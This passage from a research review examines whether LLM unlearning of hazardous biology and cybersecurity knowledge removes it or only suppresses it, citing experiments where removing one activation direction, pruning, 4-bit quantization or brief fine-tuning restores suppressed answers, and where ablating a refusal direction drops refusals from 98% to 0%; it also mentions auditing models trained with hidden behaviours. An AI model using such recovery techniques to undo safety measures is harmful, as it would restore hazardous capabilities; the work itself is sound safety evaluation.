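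Shone and Dunlap infer two main ways the unlearned models hide answers. In the first, which they compare to a backdoor, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the model's internal processing. 新智元 notes that the methods that look most successful by letter scores belong to this group.

RMU's loss function rewards something very similar, since it pushes the activations for hazardous text towards an arbitrary point. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), which introduced a later method called K-FADE, found the same pattern by measuring how far each method had shifted the model's next-token probabilities on a range of documents. A method called ELM changed them a little on nearly all documents. RMU and K-FADE changed them drastically on a narrow set, mostly texts that mentioned viruses, hacking or computer security, and the models produced gibberish on those documents.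 The same disturbance would explain why RMU did so much damage in neighbouring subjects.

A disturbance of this kind may leave the knowledge usable once somebody takes the disturbance away. Shone and Dunlap found that on cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the activations as a whole in one direction. The usual way to cancel such a shift is to remove the part of the activations that lies along it. If d is the direction, with length one, the activations h become

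h − ⟨h, d⟩ · d

and everything perpendicular to d stays as it was. For models unlearned with K-FADE and with another method, CUT, removing this one direction raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%.

This is the study's best evidence of suppression. The edit uses no new text and no training on the questions, and it only removes a single direction from the activations. Because that direction is the same for all questions, removing it could hardly supply the right answers to hundreds of unrelated ones, so the weights must still have been able to produce them.

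### A block near the output

Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR hide answers in the second way. The right answer seems to form about halfway through the model's dozens of layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Shone and Dunlap trace this to neurons that were already active on all kinds of text before unlearning. According to 新智元, unlearning multiplied these neurons' activations by 3 to 50, or by several hundred with TAR.

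A fiftyfold activation turns a neuron's small effect on a word's score into a large one. If the neuron used to lower the score by 0.1, it now lowers it by 5. Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so the word becomes about 150 times less likely relative to a word that the neuron does not affect. If the neuron lowers the scores of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, the model stops writing any of them but still ranks them in the same order, which is one way a ranking could survive unlearning.

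The early layers would then be intact, as they were in the model in which Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays. Yoon and colleagues' TOFU models are also consistent with this, since they produced the right name when given the start of the answer.

In several of the models, Shone and Dunlap returned only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. These neurons seem much more likely to have been blocking the answers to a range of hacking questions than to have contained them. Because the restored neurons come from the original model, they could have brought the answers with them, but Shone and Dunlap usually had to change more than a few dozen neurons to dislodge one fact. This comparison is rough, since the number of neurons needed to break an answer is not the number that store it.

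### The other nine models

Nine of the 23 models ranked the right answer first on half of the questions or fewer, but at least some of them probably still had the knowledge. The models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT seem to be among the nine, since they started at 32% to 47%. A model with no knowledge and its old guessing habits would score in roughly the same range. Both the letters these models chose and their answer rankings would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, yet cancelling one shift brought most of it back.

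For the rest, a low ranking has at least three possible explanations. The model may have lost the facts. The facts may remain, but a disturbance may scramble full answers as well as letters and be too complicated for a single direction to undo. Or unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that its probabilities mean little on any subject. A test on unrelated questions would identify the third case. Distinguishing the first two requires further attempts at recovery.

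Unlearning may also remove some facts from a model and only suppress others. Even after the edit, the K-FADE and CUT models did not rank the right answer first on 16% to 28% of the questions. Some of those facts may be gone. For others, the original model may have guessed correctly by luck, or the edit may not have fully undone the suppression.

### Is unlearning a form of refusal?

If unlearned models still hold the knowledge, they may have only learned to refuse certain questions. An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested this on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Earlier work had found that refusal in chatbots depends largely on one direction in the activations, so removing that direction makes a model comply. If unlearning used the same mechanism, removing the direction should also restore the biology knowledge.

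Only one of the six models allowed a clean test. It had undergone ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU meant to withstand later fine-tuning. In this model, at least, refusal and unlearning were separate. Removing the refusal direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not raise its score on the WMDP biology questions. The margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

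The experiment then tried a different direction, the average difference between the activations of the original model and those of the unlearned one on hazardous text. This is much the same idea as the shift that Shone and Dunlap removed. As a comparison, it also fine-tuned the unlearned models on school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. These are the other scores, in per cent:

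| Method | After unlearning | Best result after removing one direction | After fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 49.3 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | no confirmed recovery | 54.1 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed recovery | 44.3 |

Removing the direction reversed more than half of the drop in score that RMU had caused. Removing random directions had no such effect, and MMLU scores stayed flat, so the edit did not simply make the model better at tests. If RMU had fully achieved its aim, the activations for every hazardous token would have been the same point, c·u, and removing that direction would have left the later layers with no information about the question. Because the score partly recovered, the activations must still have carried that information in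 other directions.

Fine-tuning on the mathematics problems raised RMU's score even further, to within four points of the original score. School arithmetic contains no virology, so this fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the answers either, though it may have improved how the model handles questions.

The increases for the other methods are harder to interpret. After gradient difference, the model's MMLU score was 24.9%, no better than guessing, and fine-tuning raised it by about 30 points, so the recovery in biology may be part of a general recovery. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so a higher multiple-choice score is little evidence of what they could explain. The model unlearned with IDK-AP, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know, gained the least from fine-tuning and only about seven points from removing one direction. IDK-AP may have removed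 more of the facts, or hidden them in a way that neither test could fully undo.

The RMU score of 53.9% overstates how much usable biology had returned. In a small sample of questions that the model got right only after the edit, 40% of its written explanations supported the answer, compared with 63% for questions it had answered correctly all along. Since some explanations failed even in the second group, part of the incoherence came from the damaged model rather than the recovery.

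As a further side effect, the IDK-AP model refused none of a general set of harmful requests in the refusal tests, whereas the original model refused 98%. A developer who used this method to make a model safer in biology would have lost its protection against other harmful requests.

### What measurements inside the network can miss

Early evidence that RMU removes knowledge also came from inside the network. Li and colleagues used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer option and pick the option with the highest sum, and these did little better than chance. But fine-tuning, and even removing one direction, have since recovered hazardous knowledge from models unlearned with RMU, so the probes failed to detect knowledge that was still there.

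The main reason is probably that a probe reads activations, whereas removal concerns the weights. On hazardous text, RMU has already disrupted the activations that the probe reads. A probe's failure can show that the answer is missing from those activations, or at least hard to read there, but not that the weights can no longer compute it under other conditions.

A linear probe can also miss information that is fully present. Suppose the answer is "yes" when two activations have the same sign and "no" when their signs differ. The two activations always determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them separates the two cases. A more flexible classifier would find the rule, but it might also learn to answer the questions itself instead of reading the answers from the model's knowledge, because the activations contain the wording of the question and its options, and the probe trains on examples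 with the right answers. A preference for long options would be enough to beat chance on WMDP. A successful probe therefore needs the same control as fine-tuning, which is a model that never learned the material.

Cancelling a shift works when the same shift affects many questions. It would fail against a method that hid each fact behind a separate change, and so would retraining on some of the facts. The result also depends on the layer and on the text used to find the direction. The forum experiment tried 16 settings for each of four of the six methods and still found no confirmed recovery for two of those four.

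Another part of Shone and Dunlap's study indicates how often such tools miss something that is present. They had an AI auditor examine 58 models that had been fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. 新智元 reports that the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of its attempts when it could see only the models' outputs, in 61% with a tool that pushed each model further in the direction of its fine-tuning, and in 75% with neuron readings as well. Hidden behaviours are not the same as hidden facts, and an auditor looking for unlearned knowledge at least knows the subject. But since a quarter of the attempts failed even with the best tools, finding no trace of knowledge inside a model does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

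These methods also require access to the original model, because researchers found the shift, or the neurons that changed most, by comparing the unlearned model with the original. A developer can do that before releasing the weights, but an outside auditor who receives only the unlearned model cannot. Compressing a model by rounding or pruning its weights can also disturb a block without teaching the model anything, and it doesn't require the original.

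## Whether compression brings back both the target and the damaged knowledge

Compression only makes a model's existing weights coarser or fewer, so it can destroy information about a forgotten answer Y but can't add any. In the notation used earlier for removal, with C for the compression,

I(C(U(θ)), Y) ≤ I(U(θ), Y)

If a compressed model again gives an answer it was made to unlearn, and it couldn't have guessed that answer, the knowledge was still in the weights. The same applies to knowledge that unlearning damaged by accident, so compression can also show whether that knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

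### How compression can undo a small change

The simplest kind of quantization rounds every weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. If m is the size of the largest weight in a group and N is the number of bits stored per weight, the spacing is m/2ᴺ⁻¹.

Suppose m is 0.2, which gives a spacing of 0.025 with four bits and about 0.0016 with eight. Suppose also that unlearning moves one weight from 0.030 to 0.033. With four bits, both values round to 0.025, so the change disappears. With eight bits, they round to about 0.0297 and 0.0328, so most of the change remains. *QUAIL* (2026) and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) both attribute the return of forgotten knowledge to changes lost in rounding.

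Pruning sets some weights, usually the smallest, to zero. If the cutoff is 0.001 and unlearning raised a weight from 0.0004 to 0.0009, pruning erases that change too.

Unlearning tends to make small changes to a model's weights because developers use low learning rates to protect its other knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that three common benchmarks use peak rates no higher than a thirtieth of the one Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 8B.

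But changes lost to rounding can't fully explain quantization's effect. A weight that moves from 0.036 to 0.039 crosses the boundary at 0.0375, so its rounded value jumps from 0.025 to 0.050. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a shift of 0.003 carries 12% of them across one (0.003 ÷ 0.025). Each of those jumps by 0.025, so the average shift across all the weights is still 0.003. Rounding redistributes the unlearning change more than it erases it, and it also adds errors to all the other weights.

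Much then depends on how well the forgetting withstands such errors. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) made small random changes to an unlearned model's weights and found that these affected its loss on the forget set much more than its loss on the retain set. Small changes to the weights may therefore undo the forgetting without destroying ordinary knowledge.

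### Pruning models that had unlearned invented authors

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested both kinds of compression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using TOFU. It used three methods to unlearn 10% of the invented authors, then compressed the resulting models without retraining. Each model's score is the average probability it gives to the right answers about the forgotten authors. The model taught about all the authors scored 0.992, and a reference model never taught about the forgotten ones scored 0.104.

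| Method | After unlearning | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 | 0.033 | 0.672 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 | 0.096 | 0.210 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.083 | 0.649 |

Pruning 30% of the weights brought back nearly everything for all three methods, far more than guessing could explain.

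Gradient difference had also damaged the model's other knowledge. Model utility, TOFU's combined score for the knowledge to keep, was 0.465, compared with 0.648 for the reference. Pruning 20% of the weights raised it to 0.637, closing about 94% of the gap. Pruning also raised the score for the forgotten authors from 0.028 to 0.979, so a developer who checked only utility would have thought the model had improved.

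The experiment also measured how far each method had moved the weights, and where. The table covers the two main parts of each layer: the attention part, which draws in information from other tokens, and the MLP, which contains the neurons. Concentration is how often the most-changed weights fell among the smallest 10% of weights, divided by how often they would by chance, so its maximum is 10.

| Part of the network | Average change (× 10⁻⁵): gradient difference / SimNPO / RMU | Concentration in the smallest weights: gradient difference / SimNPO / RMU |
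|---|---|---|
| MLP, output weights | 2.5 / 5.4 / 1.7 | 7.6 / 5.2 / 2.3 |
| MLP, input weights | 2.3 / 5.2 / 1.4 | 5.8 / 5.7 / 2.5 |
| Attention, input weights | 2.4 / 4.9 / 1.3 | 2.9 / 6.1 / 1.9 |
| Attention, output weights | 2.8 / 5.7 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 4.8 / 2.1 |

SimNPO moved the weights about twice as far as gradient difference and three to four times as far as RMU, which is consistent with it resisting 4-bit rounding and 20% pruning better than they did. The location of the changes explains less, because RMU's changes were the least concentrated in the small weights that pruning removes, yet 20% pruning almost completely reversed its unlearning.

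This is a single study posted on a forum, and it was its author's first research project in AI safety. The post misstates the size of TOFU as 450 authors instead of 200. It gives before-and-after utility figures only for gradient difference, so its evidence that pruning restores both kinds of knowledge comes from one model.

### Rounding restores retained knowledge too

Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with quantization in 2024. They used MUSE, a benchmark with one dataset of BBC news articles and another based on the Harry Potter novels. Its creators fine-tuned one model on both the forget set and the retain set, and a reference model on the retain set alone. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely each model's answers about the news articles matched the wording of the correct answers before and after 4-bit quantization.

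| Model | Articles to forget | Articles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on the retain set | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
| Gradient ascent, training on the retain set | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
| NPO, staying close to the original on the retain set | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |
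| NPO alone | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Rounding made the original and the reference worse at the articles to keep, as expected from a loss of precision. But it made most of the unlearned models better at both these and the forgotten articles. The three models with protection for the retain set ended up close to the rounded original on both. NPO without that protection recovered less, and its score on the forgotten articles stayed below the reference's. Its improvement may therefore show only that it could write coherent answers again.

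Zhang and colleagues estimate that, across both MUSE datasets, methods with such protection retained 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. Eight-bit rounding had little effect. Two more advanced 4-bit techniques, which use general sample text to reduce rounding errors, brought back about as much as plain 4-bit rounding.

RMU showed the same joint recovery on the Harry Potter set. After unlearning, the model scored zero both on questions about the novels and on the material to keep, and rounding raised these scores to 29.3 and 41.8. Rounding also raised its score for continuing passages of the novels word for word from 14.2 to 50.5. The rounded reference scored only 13.6 on the same test, so a return to fluent English can't explain the difference.

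Knowledge from pretraining can return as well. After gradient ascent, rounding raised the score on RWKU's questions about real celebrities from 27.6 to 49.3, compared with 76.4 before unlearning. After NPO, rounding raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7.

Wang and colleagues report lower averages for the news articles, 13% before rounding and 54% after. Their unprotected baselines have the same scores as those from 2024, so this is not an independent replication.

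### Why joint recovery suggests a common cause

Since compression can't restore deleted knowledge, whatever returned must have been suppressed, whether it belonged to the target or to the collateral damage.

The simplest explanation is that unlearning adds a single overlay, a small change on top of intact knowledge that impairs both the target and the damaged knowledge. If so, anything that disturbs the overlay should tend to bring both back together, as pruning did after gradient difference and rounding did on the news articles. This explanation also fits the finding by Yoon and colleagues that unlearning on paraphrased questions eased both relearning and collateral damage.

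Compression disturbs weights throughout the network at once. If unlearning had suppressed the target knowledge and the damaged knowledge through two separate changes, both easily disrupted, compression would undo both. Joint recovery is therefore strong evidence that both kinds of knowledge were suppressed, but weaker evidence that the same change suppressed them. A more selective test would reverse the unlearning changes in one part of the network at a time and check whether scores on the target and damaged knowledge always rise together.

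### Cases where they do not return together

Damage that remained after the target returned would be evidence against a common overlay. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) reports such a case on TOFU, using trained adapters (small sets of weights added to a frozen model) and simulated 4-bit rounding. After gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten authors from 0.028 to 0.262, but accuracy on the authors to keep only from 0.521 to 0.540. After gradient difference, accuracy rose from 0.008 to 0.151 on the forgotten authors and from 0.510 to 0.538 on the authors to keep. Models that had hardly unlearned anything scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on the authors to keep, so much of the damage apparently remained.

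Two findings give reason to doubt this result. First, in the 8-bit simulation, every model scored exactly zero on the forgotten authors, including an NPO model that scored 0.636 without rounding and 0.613 with the coarser 4-bit version. The 8-bit simulation used the same spacing between rounded values for the whole model, so a few very large weights may have made it far too coarse. Second, when Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the model and applied real 4-bit rounding, the forgotten answers did not return. After gradient ascent, for example, accuracy on them fell from 0.070 to 0.014.

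The 2024 results contain the opposite case. Gradient ascent with training on the retain set lowered the score on the retained Harry Potter material from 66.9 to 44.2, and rounding raised it to 51.9, slightly above the rounded original's 50.5. The score for reproducing the novels word for word rose only from 0.0 to 17.9, compared with 85.3 for the rounded original and 13.6 for the rounded reference. Relative to the rounded original, the damage was gone, but most of the exact wording did not return. An overlay common to the target and the damaged knowledge therefore can't explain all of the forgetting. Some of the wording may have been removed, or it may have been suppressed by a change that survives rounding.

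Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, reran the same unlearning methods on MUSE and mostly failed to reproduce the 2024 recovery of either kind of knowledge. On the news articles, NPO lowered the score for the forgotten material from 63.7 to 37.3 and the score for the retained material from 55.2 to 35.6. After 4-bit rounding, the scores were 37.5 and 34.3. Differences in training settings may explain the conflicting results, but recovery clearly depends on more than the choice of unlearning method.

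Pruning does not always restore forgotten knowledge either. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) combined RMU with two pruning techniques that removed 25% of Llama-3 8B's weights. Accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions stayed between about 28% and 32%, whichever step came first. Those techniques use sample text to choose which weights to remove, so they may have kept changes made by unlearning that pruning by weight size alone would have deleted.

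These failures don't show that unlearning removed the knowledge, even where it did severe damage. Deeb and Roger's strongest RMU runs ruined other knowledge but left the target dates recoverable.

### Making forgetting survive compression

Larger changes to the weights should survive rounding better than small ones. Zhang and colleagues tried this with SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. Combined with gradient ascent and training on the retain set, SURE kept the score for questions about the Harry Potter novels at 4.8 after rounding, compared with 33.7 without it. But at full precision, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and its score on general trivia fell from 6.7 to zero.

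Khan and Sohel explain this conflict with a bound. If unlearning raises the loss on the forget set by M and moves the weights by at most ρ, the loss must rise at an average rate of at least M/ρ. Halving ρ to protect other knowledge doubles this minimum. A steep loss means that some small change to the weights would undo much of the forgetting, but rounding won't necessarily make that change. Their remedy trains the model to forget under simulated rounding as well. It kept accuracy on the forgotten authors at 0.044, but accuracy on the authors to keep collapsed to 0.045.

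Wang and colleagues avoided such a collapse by simulating rounding only on the most sensitive weights and updating only the layers that matter most for forgetting. When they used gradient ascent while keeping the model close to the original on the retain set, the rounded model scored 33.0 on the forgotten news articles, near the rounded reference's 36.0. It scored 38.9 on the articles to keep, below the reference's 46.5, so preventing the target's return also left some of the collateral damage in place.

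The best result came from Abitante and colleagues, who unlearned the Harry Potter novels by training adapters at a high learning rate and merging them into the model before rounding it to 4 bits. After gradient ascent, the rounded model scored 0.0 on questions about the novels and 50.3 on the material to keep, close to the 51.1 that the original model scored after rounding. On the news articles, the same approach hardly made the model forget (60.1 before rounding, against 63.7 originally). The Harry Potter knowledge may have been removed, but a larger change that only suppressed it would survive 4-bit rounding just as well.

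## What methods built to resist relearning show

If unlearned knowledge returns because unlearning changed the weights too little, a deeper change should stop it from returning. Earlier experiments, such as those that added noise to image classifiers or unlearned on paraphrased questions, gave this idea some support. Methods designed to withstand later training test it more directly.

### Making the forgetting hold at nearby weights

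Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat later fine-tuning as a small shift δ in the unlearned weights θ. Let L_f be the loss that unlearning minimises, such as NPO's, which is low when the model has forgotten. Ordinary unlearning makes L_f low only at θ itself. Fan and colleagues require it to stay low after any shift of length up to ρ:

minimise over θ: [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ)] + λ · (loss on the retain set)

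The small weight shift that increases L_f the most points along its gradient, so the maximum is roughly L_f(θ) + ρ · ‖gradient of L_f‖. Minimising this maximum flattens the loss around the unlearned weights. The technique is called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and developers already used it to help models generalise.

Fan and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it for one pass on 20, 40 or 60 texts from the forget set. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The model scored about 64% before unlearning.

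| Method | After unlearning | After 20 texts | After 40 texts | After 60 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 55 | 63 | 64 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28 | 35 | 55 | 56 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 63 | 64 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 |

After relearning on 20 texts, NPO with SAM scored only five points above guessing, compared with 18 for NPO alone. After 60 texts, NPO with SAM had regained more than three quarters of the original model's margin over guessing. Sixty texts could hardly teach a model the answers to over a thousand questions, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights. Flattening seems to have increased the distance the weights must move before the knowledge returns.

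RMU benefited least, which Fan and colleagues attribute to it changing only three layers, while fine-tuning can change every layer. Applying the worst-case shifts to the first seven layers rather than just those three made RMU more resistant to relearning.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) prepares a model for whole fine-tuning runs instead of a single shift. During unlearning, it repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the fine-tuned model still performs badly on the hazardous material. Its weakness is that the real attack may differ from the simulated ones. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's developers showed it was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a few weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that TAR withstood most of its developers' attacks, but that a few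 restored performance completely.

### The retest of RepNoise

RepNoise, short for representation noising, makes the activations for harmful text resemble random noise throughout the network's layers, which should leave little useful structure for fine-tuning to build on. Unlike flattening, RepNoise is meant to destroy the internal representation of the harmful material, so its resistance to relearning might look like evidence that the knowledge was removed.

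Deeb and Roger ran their test of held-out facts on a model supplied by the developers of RepNoise, trying many more learning rates and training lengths than in their other experiments. After retraining with the best settings, the model did as well on the held-out questions as the retrained original model. RepNoise had left the knowledge in the model and only made it harder to find the training settings that recover it.

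Lee and colleagues found another weakness in RepNoise when they tested it on WMDP. It withstood some kinds of relearning, but was much more vulnerable when they slightly shrank and perturbed all the weights before fine-tuning. Changing the weights this way taught the model nothing about biology, so the effect is further evidence that RepNoise obstructs training.

### Slow relearning without removal

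Slow relearning can therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or that something makes fine-tuning inefficient. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, by Tran and Woo (2026), unintentionally makes this ambiguity precise. It defines the delay as

sum over fine-tuning steps of (current loss on the forget set − lowest loss that training can reach)

For gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, Tran and Woo prove that the delay is at most

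κ · (loss after unlearning − lowest loss that training can reach)

where κ is the condition number, the steepest curvature of the bowl divided by the shallowest. A large κ slows training because the steps must be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress along the shallowest one slow. Each step there reduces the remaining error by a fraction 1/κ. With κ = 10, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 steps. With κ = 1,000, it takes about 2,300.

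Neither factor in this bound measures how much information the weights hold. A method could make relearning a hundred times slower by changing the shape of the loss, without removing any knowledge.

Tran and Woo's own method tries to increase both the loss and the condition number. It raises the loss by gradient ascent, and at every step it mixes the weights with fresh random ones, because untrained networks tend to have high condition numbers. This noise can also destroy information, so the method may remove some knowledge as well as obstruct training. In image classifiers, the versions with noise delayed relearning for a long time and had accuracy close to that of a retrained network.

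The results were different for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. When Tran and Woo added their techniques to two existing methods for unlearning nudity, the models produced fewer nude images but relearned the content slightly sooner. Adding noise to the first method, ESD, lowered the share of nude images from 41% to 22% and the relearning delay from 538 to 524. Adding noise and gradient ascent to the second, SalUn, lowered the share from 50% to 25% and the delay from 530 to 507. Tran and Woo suspect that this happened because they trained the image generator with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. If so, the delay depends partly on the fine-tuning procedure and can't by itself measure what the model has kept.

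Slower relearning is not always better. If an unlearned model takes much longer to learn the material than a model that had never seen it, given the same training, missing knowledge doesn't explain the extra time.

### Moving weights and suppressing features

Swapping two neurons isn't the only way to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. In many networks, a developer can also multiply the weights going into a neuron by ten and divide those coming out by ten. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, use such symmetries to move the weights away from the original model during unlearning. They choose moves that minimise

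(squared size of the gradients on the forget set) − β · (distance moved)²

while keeping the retain loss almost unchanged. One version uses exact symmetries. Another approximates them by changing only weight directions that the retained data hardly use.

WARP is meant to protect against an attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model. The difference between the two sets of weights can resemble the gradient on a forgotten photograph, which helps the attacker reconstruct the photograph or recognise that it was in the training data. WARP made both attacks less successful. For one unlearning method, an attacker with access to the weights ranked a forgotten image above a new one 66% of the time without WARP and 53% with it; guessing would give 50%.

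These experiments concern privacy attacks, not relearning. Applying an exact symmetry to the weights removes no more knowledge than swapping neurons does, but it can change the gradients and therefore the speed of fine-tuning. Slower relearning after such a transformation would therefore not show that the knowledge was gone.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) targets concepts in a model's activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites those activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as viral infection. CRISP selects features that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then fine-tunes the model to suppress them on hazardous text while preserving its activations on harmless text. This changes the model's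 weights, whereas earlier methods of this kind switched features off only while the model was running.

On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, while RMU lowered it to 34.5%. CRISP also preserved more knowledge of the surrounding field. When asked to continue a harmless sentence about viruses, the RMU model produced a jumble of short words, while the CRISP model wrote a coherent explanation.

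This precision is useful, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed. A model may be able to retrieve a fact in several ways, and CRISP trains it only to stop using certain features in certain contexts. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain elsewhere in the network, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

### Copying only the outputs

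Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used it to separate a model's behavior from what its weights contain.

Lee and colleagues trained two small models from scratch. One, with 100 million weights, learned English and Korean, and the target for unlearning was Korean. The other, with 300 million, learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the targets were multiplication and division. For each, they also trained a reference model, which they call the oracle, without the target material.

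The most revealing experiment used the oracle as a perfect teacher for unlearning. The full model was trained to match the oracle's outputs on both the material to keep and the material to forget, until the two behaved almost identically. A second student was trained the same way from random weights. Both students and the oracle were then fine-tuned on the target material for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and the fastest relearning at each point was recorded.

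The student that started from the full model relearned the target quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. All three had nearly the same outputs before relearning, so the difference must have come from what remained in the first student's weights. A model can therefore match a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly and still keep the knowledge.

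The student's slow relearning is also much better evidence that the knowledge is absent than a RepNoise model's slow relearning. Nothing in the student's training was designed to obstruct fine-tuning, it had no old weights to return to, and it relearned at the same speed as a model without the knowledge.

Developers don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. They unlearned the full models with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains a model to give every token the same probability on the forget set), then distilled each into a randomly initialised student. These students relearned substantially more slowly than the unlearned models, in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle.

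Mutual information helps to explain why. Let S be the student's weights, D the text used for distillation, and O the teacher's outputs on that text. Since everything else about the student's training is random or unrelated to the forgotten answer Y,

I(S, Y) ≤ I((D, O), Y)

If the text and the outputs together reveal nothing about the answer, the student cannot contain it, even if the teacher's weights do.

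The teacher's output probabilities can still reveal an answer that the teacher never gives. If gradient ascent has made 1948 far less likely than 1949, a student that copies those probabilities may copy that clue. MaxEnt leaves fewer such clues because it evens out the probabilities. The student may also pick up knowledge from the distillation text, which in Lee and colleagues' work included Korean documents and multiplication problems. The student was trained to match the teacher's predictions on this text rather than the real next tokens, but it still processed the text as input.

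The quality of the teacher affected how well the distilled model resisted relearning. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of the additions and subtractions it was meant to retain, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. The model distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant than the one distilled from the MaxEnt teacher.

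Distillation would probably make collateral damage permanent too. If unlearning has suppressed knowledge of harmless virology along with the target, the teacher's outputs no longer express that knowledge, and a newly initialised student has no other way to learn it. A developer would therefore need to restore the neighbouring knowledge before distilling.

### Copying into a damaged network

Starting a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

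student weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random weights

Here β sets the noise strength. The copy is intact when α = 0 and completely random when α = β = 1. The damaged copy is then trained by distillation on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains most of its performance on the material to be retained.

For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computing power needed for the repair, which grew with α. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only with more damage, at an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. The suppression account predicts this gradual improvement if the knowledge survives in the old weights.

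The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and β = 0, so they multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. Shrinking the weights removes no information, because dividing by 0.75 reverses it. Any removal had to come from the distillation that followed. UNDO did slow relearning on WMDP in both biology and cybersecurity, but its balance between resistance and general performance was similar to SAM's and RepNoise's. They also had no Gemma model trained on filtered data to show how slowly a model that never had the knowledge would learn it.

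### What resistance costs

The table shows how each method affected the knowledge or images it was supposed to preserve. The scores are percentages. The comparisons differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the score measures | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM with NPO | MMLU, Zephyr-7B | 44 (NPO alone) | 42 |
| SAM with gradient difference | MMLU, Zephyr-7B | 43 (gradient difference alone) | 46 |
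| SAM with RMU | MMLU, Zephyr-7B | 57 (RMU alone) | 57 |
| UNDO, α = 0.25 | MMLU, Gemma-2-2B | 55 (original) | 49 |
| CRISP | High-school and college biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 (original) | 74.1 |
| WARP, largest loss | New images, image classifier | 80.8 (without WARP) | 79.7 |
| Tran and Woo's method, with noise | Retained training images | 93.0 (retrained) | 88.1 |

For TAR, Lee and colleagues could not find settings that kept reasonable performance in the time they had.

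SAM appears to do almost no further damage to general ability, but NPO and gradient difference had already lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from about 58% to 44% and 43%, respectively, before SAM was added. RMU kept nearly all of the original score, but even with SAM it lost most of its unlearning effect after relearning on 20 texts. Among these methods, substantial resistance to relearning therefore came only with a substantial loss of general ability.

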